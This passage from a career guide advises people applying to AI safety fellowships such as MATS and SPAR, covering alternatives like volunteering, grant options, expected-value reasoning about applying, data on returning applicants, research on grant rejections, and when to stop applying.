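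These figures are all correlations, and nobody has tested whether gaining a referee or a blog post improves an otherwise identical applicant's chances. A mentored project like those SPAR offers is a good bet partly because it provides relevant research, something to publish and a referee who has seen the applicant work, so it doesn't matter much which of these explains the correlations.

### Helping instead of applying

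*Stop Applying And Get To Work*, a forum post from November 2025, describes the cost of repeated applications. Its author began moving into AI safety full-time in March 2025, spent about seven months mostly applying for jobs and fellowships, and came to think this had trained them to look competent rather than be competent. Time spent getting better at applications is especially hard to justify for someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

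The author recommends choosing the risk you most want to reduce, picking one to three promising ways to reduce it, and finding out who already works on them. The author then suggests offering those people help with a specific problem you've noticed and can fix, so that a busy person can accept without much thought. The advice is limited to people who expect advanced AI soon, have struggled to find a position, can motivate themselves and have enough money.

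Some people have got jobs by volunteering. Bryce Robertson volunteered for the organisation behind AISafety.com's resources, did good work without prompting, and ended up running it. Another person volunteered for a similar site and now works at Redwood Research. Organisations learn more about someone from months of their work than from an application form. But these are successes that people remembered, and nobody has counted the volunteers who didn't get jobs.

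The most common objection was about money. One commenter had seen people feel pressured to quit jobs or degrees when quitting would have put their families in financial trouble. Another recommended that anyone with dependants or no safety net focus on earning. A third thought people who quit should have at least six months' more savings than they expect to need, and preferably a year's. The author replied that applications are unpaid too, so people could at least spend those hours on useful work. That is a good reason to redirect the ten hours a week someone spends on applications, but not to leave a job.

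Several people pointed out that there is no need to choose. Most people with a job can find four to eight hours a week, which is enough for the six-week project above. One commenter who couldn't afford to go unpaid had organised mentoring programmes and led a project at AI Safety Camp part-time, while still applying for suitable roles.

Policy work is a harder case. A commenter argued that lobbying is difficult without the right network and credentials, and that people who don't know what they're doing can cause real harm. The author suggested low-risk tasks, such as fixing mistakes on an organisation's website, and relied on experienced people to warn newcomers off bad ideas. That seems fine for website fixes, but a newcomer who emails legislators may do damage before anyone warns them. It would be safer to do policy work under someone who already has relationships with policymakers.

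Unpaid work after a rejection can also raise concerns about exploitation. When somebody suggested that programmes link to the post in their rejection emails, another commenter thought it would read like a refusal to pay followed by a request to do the work for free. The post's author believes most AI safety organisations want to pay people who do valuable work, if they have the money. Volunteers can protect themselves by agreeing on a defined task and an end date, and by asking early whether the organisation has any budget for a paid role.

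### Grants and free advice

Some funders will pay for this period. BlueDot offers small *Rapid Grants* and larger *Career Transition Grants*. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, offers *Career development and transition funding*. In August 2026, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, a long-standing source of small grants.

| Grant | Amount | Decision time | Main conditions |
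| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days | Covers time, living costs and computing; favours people in BlueDot's community |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About 2 weeks | Full-time only, with no job alongside; evidence of recent progress |
| Coefficient Giving | No stated range | Usually within 6 weeks | Any country; covers self-study, degrees and unpaid internships |
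| Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000–$150,000 | Slower than usual at first | Individuals can apply at any time; favours early-stage projects |

The maximum amounts are misleading. BlueDot has made 1,359 Rapid Grants worth $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200, which might pay for a project and a few weeks of living costs. Its 84 Career Transition Grants average about $63,000. BlueDot can't send money to certain countries, including India and China, so Coefficient Giving is a better first option for applicants there. EA Funds says the Transformative AI Fund started with only about $1 million, which would cover 12 or 13 grants of $80,000.

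These are competitive too, so it is risky to quit a job before an application succeeds. A safer order is to keep the job, do a small project, with a Rapid Grant if it needs money, and use the result as evidence when asking for enough to go full-time. Part-time study can also get funding. Coefficient Giving paid for Robi Rahman to spend four months on part-time study and internships while he finished a master's degree. He later worked at the research organisation Epoch AI and is now at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

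Career advice is easier to get, and much of it is free. 80,000 Hours offers one-on-one calls and sometimes introduces people to hiring managers, but it doesn't accept everyone, according to AISafety.com's list of *Advisors*. Since September 2026 it has also had an AI adviser that anyone can use without applying (Addison, Luca and Cheng, 2026, *AI Uplift for Careers*). Probably Good advises people at all career stages, and Successif specialises in experienced professionals, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. An adviser can help more if the applicant shares the rejected application and the stage it reached than if they ask a general question about how to get into AI safety.

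## Is it worth applying again, and when should one stop?

MATS encourages rejected applicants to apply again. It says that a previous application doesn't count against anyone and that it routinely accepts people who have applied "numerous times". Applications for the Summer 2027 cohort open on 17 December, about a month after the Winter 2027 offers were due.

### How returning applicants do

About a quarter of Summer 2026 MATS applicants had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Two-thirds of ranked applicants got offers that round. If that rate was the same for both groups, about 10% of returning applicants and 4% of first-timers got an offer.

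The commentary on the page attributes most of this gap to the early stages, before mentors were involved, but the counts on the same page suggest otherwise.

| | Returning | First-time | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 567 | 1,633 | |
| Reached empirical stream review | 278 (49%) | 513 (31%) | 1.6 |
| Ranked, as a share of those who reached it | 72 (25.9%) | 75 (14.6%) | 1.8 |
| Ranked in any track, as a share of all applicants | 86 (15.2%) | 102 (6.2%) | 2.4 |

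Returning applicants had an advantage at both steps, slightly larger at the mentors' step. The central grading doesn't explain why mentors preferred them, since the two groups' average composite scores at that point were almost the same (2.51 and 2.44). Perhaps returning applicants had done more relevant research, or knew better which streams would suit them.

None of this proves that reapplying helps, because stronger people may be more likely to come back. To use invented numbers, suppose a fifth of new applicants each have a 25% chance of getting ranked and the rest have a 1.5% chance, for an average of 6.2%. If everyone who missed out were equally likely to return, and nobody improved, returning applicants would do slightly worse than newcomers (5.6%), because the programme would already have taken some of the best. To reach 15.2% without anyone improving, the stronger applicants would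 have to be almost seven times as likely to return as the weaker ones. That is possible, but the difference is large enough that some returning applicants had probably improved.

MATS can't separate the two explanations yet, because the form only recorded whether someone had applied before. It recommends recording which round they applied in and how far they got.

### Is another application worth the time?

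Pivotal has published a calculator that treats an application as a bet:

expected value = chance of acceptance × (stipend + intangible value − income forgone) + value of information − cost of applying

The intangible value covers career benefits and whatever good the applicant expects to do. Pivotal sets the value of information, meaning what people learn by applying, at £10. It works through two fictional cases, both with a stipend of £7,500. An undergraduate would give up £3,000 of part-time income and puts the intangible value at £8,000. A professional would give up £16,000 and puts it at £10,000.

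| Applicant | Chance | Net value of a place | Cost of applying | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undergraduate, 4 hours at £20 | 2% | £12,500 | £80 | +£180 |
| Professional, 3 hours at £60 | 10% | £1,500 | £180 | −£20 |
| Same professional, 2 hours | 10% | £1,500 | £120 | +£40 |

The undergraduate should apply even if their chance is only 0.6%. The professional's result is much more sensitive to the estimates. If they valued the intangible benefits at £10,200 instead of £10,000, the three-hour application would break even, and nobody can estimate those benefits to within £200.

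MATS pays more but also takes more time. The applicant who got in despite rejections from eight streams spent 35 to 40 hours applying, including only two on the first form and ten preparing for an interview. Most applicants don't get far enough to spend that long. The average is about 16 hours if the same share of people reach each stage as in Summer 2026.

Suppose an applicant values their time at $30 an hour, would otherwise earn $9,000 over the twelve weeks, and puts the intangible value of a place at $10,000. With the $19,200 stipend, a place is worth $20,200 to them after subtracting the lost earnings. At the average 5.7% chance of getting in, applying is worth about $670 after costs. For an applicant who values their time at $60 an hour, would otherwise earn $30,000, and puts the intangible value at $15,000, applying loses about $730 on average.

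However, applicants don't have to commit to all 16 hours at the start. The first form takes about two hours, and those who get through can then reconsider. People who reached stream review in Summer 2026 had a 16% chance of an offer. At those odds, continuing would be worth about $2,300 to the first person, even with an expected 29 more hours of work. The second person would still lose money on average, so they should probably write to only one or two streams, or skip the round.

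Pivotal strongly favours applying. It tells people who get a negative result to apply anyway if the result feels wrong, and people who get a positive result but feel unsure to trust the numbers. But it says someone probably shouldn't apply if they have a 1% chance, a very strong alternative and doubts about working in AI safety at all.

Programmes benefit from a large pool of applicants and lose little when rejected applicants spend time applying, especially when LLMs do the early grading. In Summer 2026, MATS deliberately took in more applicants than its mentors could review, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Programmes may well be sincere when they encourage people to reapply, but applicants have reason to work out for themselves whether it is worth their time.

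### The dispute over Pivotal's model

One discouraged applicant raised several objections to the calculator. They expected a few applicants to have a good chance and most to have almost none. They also pointed out that for people already applying as much as they can, each application takes time from another, probably one with better odds. Applications that lead to interviews teach the applicant more, and someone who focuses on them is more likely to have two offers to compare at once. Finally, rejections are demotivating, while interviews are motivating even if they don't lead to an offer.

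The MATS data support the first objection, though less strongly than some of the commentary does. In the empirical pool, streams ranked 97 of the 338 people in the highest fifth (29%) and 22 of the 1,010 in the bottom 60% (2.2%). Since the highest fifth got two-thirds of all the rankings, the average chance is a poor guide for almost everyone. MATS describes the bottom 60% as having essentially no chance of a ranking and the top tenth as having a 60–70% chance. The second figure is too high, because even if all 97 had been in the top tenth, the rate there would have been only about 57%.

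Pivotal's author replied that most people aren't spending all their energy on applications, and that the value people put on their time should cover most of the other drawbacks. Someone who earns £50 an hour but enjoys applying might value an hour of it at £5, while someone unemployed who hates it might choose £200. The author also thinks that what someone would otherwise do during the fellowship matters far more than the time spent applying, because the fellowship takes over 100 times as many hours. The author agreed with the critic that people should subtract the intangible value of the alternative, such as contacts made in a current job.

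The £200 hourly price would turn the undergraduate's +£180 into −£540. But an hourly price is an odd way to account for demotivation, because a rejection can hurt for days after a two-hour application. It would be better to subtract a separate cost for being rejected, multiplied by the chance of rejection. For the undergraduate, the application stops being worthwhile if a rejection costs them more than about £184, or nine hours of their time, and many people lose more than that to a bad week.

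The objection about alternatives also seems right for people who apply a lot. They should compare a fellowship with the next-best application they could write, but the calculator accounts for that alternative only if they include it in the value they put on their time.

### How many applications to send

SPAR recommends applying to as many projects as time and energy allow. In Fall 2025, the acceptance rate was 13% for people who applied to one or two projects and 33% for those who applied to six to ten. The average per application fell from about 9 percentage points to 4, but each extra application was still associated with an increase of about 3 points. This compares different people, so the extra applications may not have caused the whole increase.

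MATS doesn't limit how many streams a person can apply to, but it advises that applying to more doesn't improve the odds much. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* reports that people who applied to more streams tended to have higher composite scores (a correlation of 0.43), and that extra streams helped only a little after accounting for the score. It also reports that about 73% of the people who accepted offers went to one of their top three choices.

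Both programmes can be right, because each extra application takes more time at MATS. MATS estimates that a strong stream application takes 45 to 90 minutes, but the successful applicant found it took closer to two hours, and everything was due within about a week. At that pace, someone with 12 hours that week can write six good applications, and would have to rush to write a dozen. The applicant regretted applying to nine streams, including one whose work they weren't excited about, and now recommends three to five. They also suggest favouring streams with several mentors, since one application then reaches several people.

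At SPAR, it makes sense to apply to most of the projects that fit, including some less popular ones, which SPAR marks with a badge. At MATS, it's better to stop once another application would make the existing ones worse. Applying to several programmes is sensible as long as the answers can share material.

### Does a near miss make people stronger?

Research funding has much better data on rejection than fellowships do. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 623 junior scientists who narrowly missed getting an R01, the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with 561 who narrowly got one. The two groups looked similar beforehand, but the winners received an average of $1.3 million over five years.

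Over the next five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. But these figures include only people who stayed active in the NIH system. The near misses were more likely to leave, and Wang and colleagues estimate that a near miss led to a 12.6% chance of leaving permanently over ten years.

If the weaker scientists quit after being rejected, those who stayed would look better even if rejection had taught them nothing. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had the same dropout rate, and found that the near misses still did better. They concluded that setbacks probably improve some people's work.

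A larger replication casts doubt on this. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* covers 14 programmes at six funders. Among people near the cut-off who later reapplied, those who had been rejected had more highly cited work. But the difference disappeared when the comparison included everyone near the cut-off, whether or not they reapplied. Most likely, rejected scientists tended to reapply only if their work was going well. One of the paper's reviewers noted that the whole effect seemed to come from a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund.

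There is stronger evidence that near misses hurt people's chances of later funding. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch grant for people who had recently finished a PhD. Of those who narrowly won, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those who narrowly lost. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in funding, not counting the original grant.

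Part of the reason is that only 40% of the losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate of 25% per applicant, about 15% would have won, closing roughly 30% of the gap. This estimate is rough, since the people who didn't apply might have had worse chances than those who did. Bol and colleagues suggest telling rejected applicants how close they came, so that people who nearly won don't assume their odds are too low to try again.

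The replication found a much smaller gap near the cut-off, with 20% of winners and 18% of losers getting later funding. It also found that winners applied more often but did not get better review scores. In the UK, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that winning an early grant led to more research income later but no other differences in academic output across the whole sample.

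Fellowship applicants are usually earlier in their careers than these scientists, and a twelve-week fellowship is worth much less than an R01 grant. Most applicants also aren't near misses. For the few who are, such as people on the MATS waitlist, the main lesson is to apply again, because some people in their position give up too soon. There is little reason to think the rejection itself made them better researchers.

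### What changes between attempts?

*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examines people who failed repeatedly. Its data include 776,721 R01 grant applications by 139,091 scientists. The scientists who eventually succeeded had failed about as many times as those who never succeeded, and among people with many failures, the two groups' first applications had scored about the same.

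Unlike the other group, the eventual winners improved their scores over their run of failures, and the time between their attempts got shorter. This difference was visible early in the run. The evidence for improvement from the first application to the second was weaker (p = 0.09), so one disappointing second attempt doesn't mean much.

Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which an application has many parts. For each part, the applicant either reuses the best version from their last k attempts or writes a new one, whose quality is random. If the best version has quality x, from 0 to 1, the chance of replacing it is (1 − x)^α. People keep improving only if k is greater than 1/α. If α is 0.5, for instance, someone replaces a part of quality 0.9 about a third of the time, and must draw on more than two past attempts to keep improving. People below that threshold work just as hard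 but keep discarding good parts.

This is a simple model, and fellowship applications have fewer parts than grant proposals. But it suggests keeping the answers that got someone through a stage and rewriting the ones that probably didn't. It helps to save every application with a note of how far it got.

### Being rejected many times

One person applied for advertised AI safety fellowships and scholarships every year for at least five years and was rejected by all of them. This person nevertheless advises decision-makers at large technology companies on AI safety, and politicians cited their work in parliament twice in a single year. The adviser recommends continuing to apply, but also looking outside the effective altruism community and accepting that a fellowship may never come. Their experience shows that someone can have influence without a fellowship. It is less clear whether five years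 of applications were a good use of their time, since they evidently had other ways into the field.

Another applicant was rejected in earlier MATS rounds, then got interviews with twelve mentors and offers from five in Summer 2024. They came to think their main problem had been that they lacked exciting AI safety research, not that they had applied to too few mentors. By 2024 they had worked on a benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from models and on tests of AI autonomy at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and these two projects interested mentors most. One offer came from a mentor whose written questions they hadn't answered.

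This applicant kept applying and eventually succeeded, but their record had changed a great deal in the meantime. Someone who reapplies every four months with much the same record shouldn't expect the same result.

Repeated rejection is also hard emotionally. One person who reached the last stage of a hiring round felt they had wasted nearly all their free time for a month on work tests. Another found rejection harder because their right to stay in the US depended on getting a job. *how to properly reject ai safety fellowship applicants* describes the frustration of people who keep being told to take BlueDot's courses when they have already taken them or been rejected many times. They can feel stuck at the start.

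A podcast host at 80,000 Hours was so upset when the organisation turned her down in 2018 that she took a five-hour bus ride to stay with a friend. A few days later she reread the rejection email and noticed it contained specific feedback. She followed it and took a research job elsewhere, and 80,000 Hours hired her in 2020. She now tells friends when she applies for something, so that she doesn't have to hide a rejection. Waiting a few days before deciding what to change also seems wise.

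It may also help to set a limit before a round starts, such as 20 hours of work or two programmes. Someone with a decent job can reasonably apply once or twice a year. MATS now runs three rounds a year, and reaching the final stage each time could take more than 100 hours.

### When to stop

The number of rejections is a poor guide to when to stop. Using the same invented numbers as before, and assuming two-thirds of ranked applicants get offers, a new applicant has a 4.1% chance of an offer. After five rejections in a row, their chance in the next round is still 2.5%, and after ten it is 1.7%. About 40% of even the stronger applicants would be rejected five times in a row.

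The stage someone reaches is much better evidence. Suppose 80% of the stronger applicants reach stream review in any one round, compared with 26% of the rest. Someone who fails to reach it three times in a row has only about a 0.5% chance of being one of the stronger applicants, down from 20% at the start. This assumes the errors are independent, but an LLM grader could undervalue the same record three times, so the true fall is probably smaller. Missing stream review three times is still much more informative than being rejected by mentors three times.

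A reasonable rule is to stop applying to a programme after two or three attempts that got no further than the first one, if the applicant made real changes each time. New research, a new referee or a much better test score would count, but a reworded essay wouldn't. If nothing has changed since the last attempt, it's usually better to skip a round than to give up. Someone who keeps reaching interviews has a good reason to continue, even after several rejections, because they may just need a mentor with the right project.

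Stopping sooner makes sense if applying takes time away from the work that would strengthen future applications, or if the applicant needs the income. A good job offer in the field is another reason to stop, since a fellowship is mostly a way of getting one. Some people also learn from a work test that they don't enjoy the work. One applicant to a grantmaking organisation was glad to have done its trial for that reason, despite being rejected.

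People who give up on one programme can still try other fellowships or other kinds of AI safety work. Someone who never gets past MATS's central grading might do better at SPAR, where mentors read the applications themselves. If several programmes with different selection methods reject someone early, despite real improvements, a different role is probably a better option than more research fellowships. Operations, communications and ordinary engineering jobs use other skills, and people can apply for them without waiting for the next cohort.
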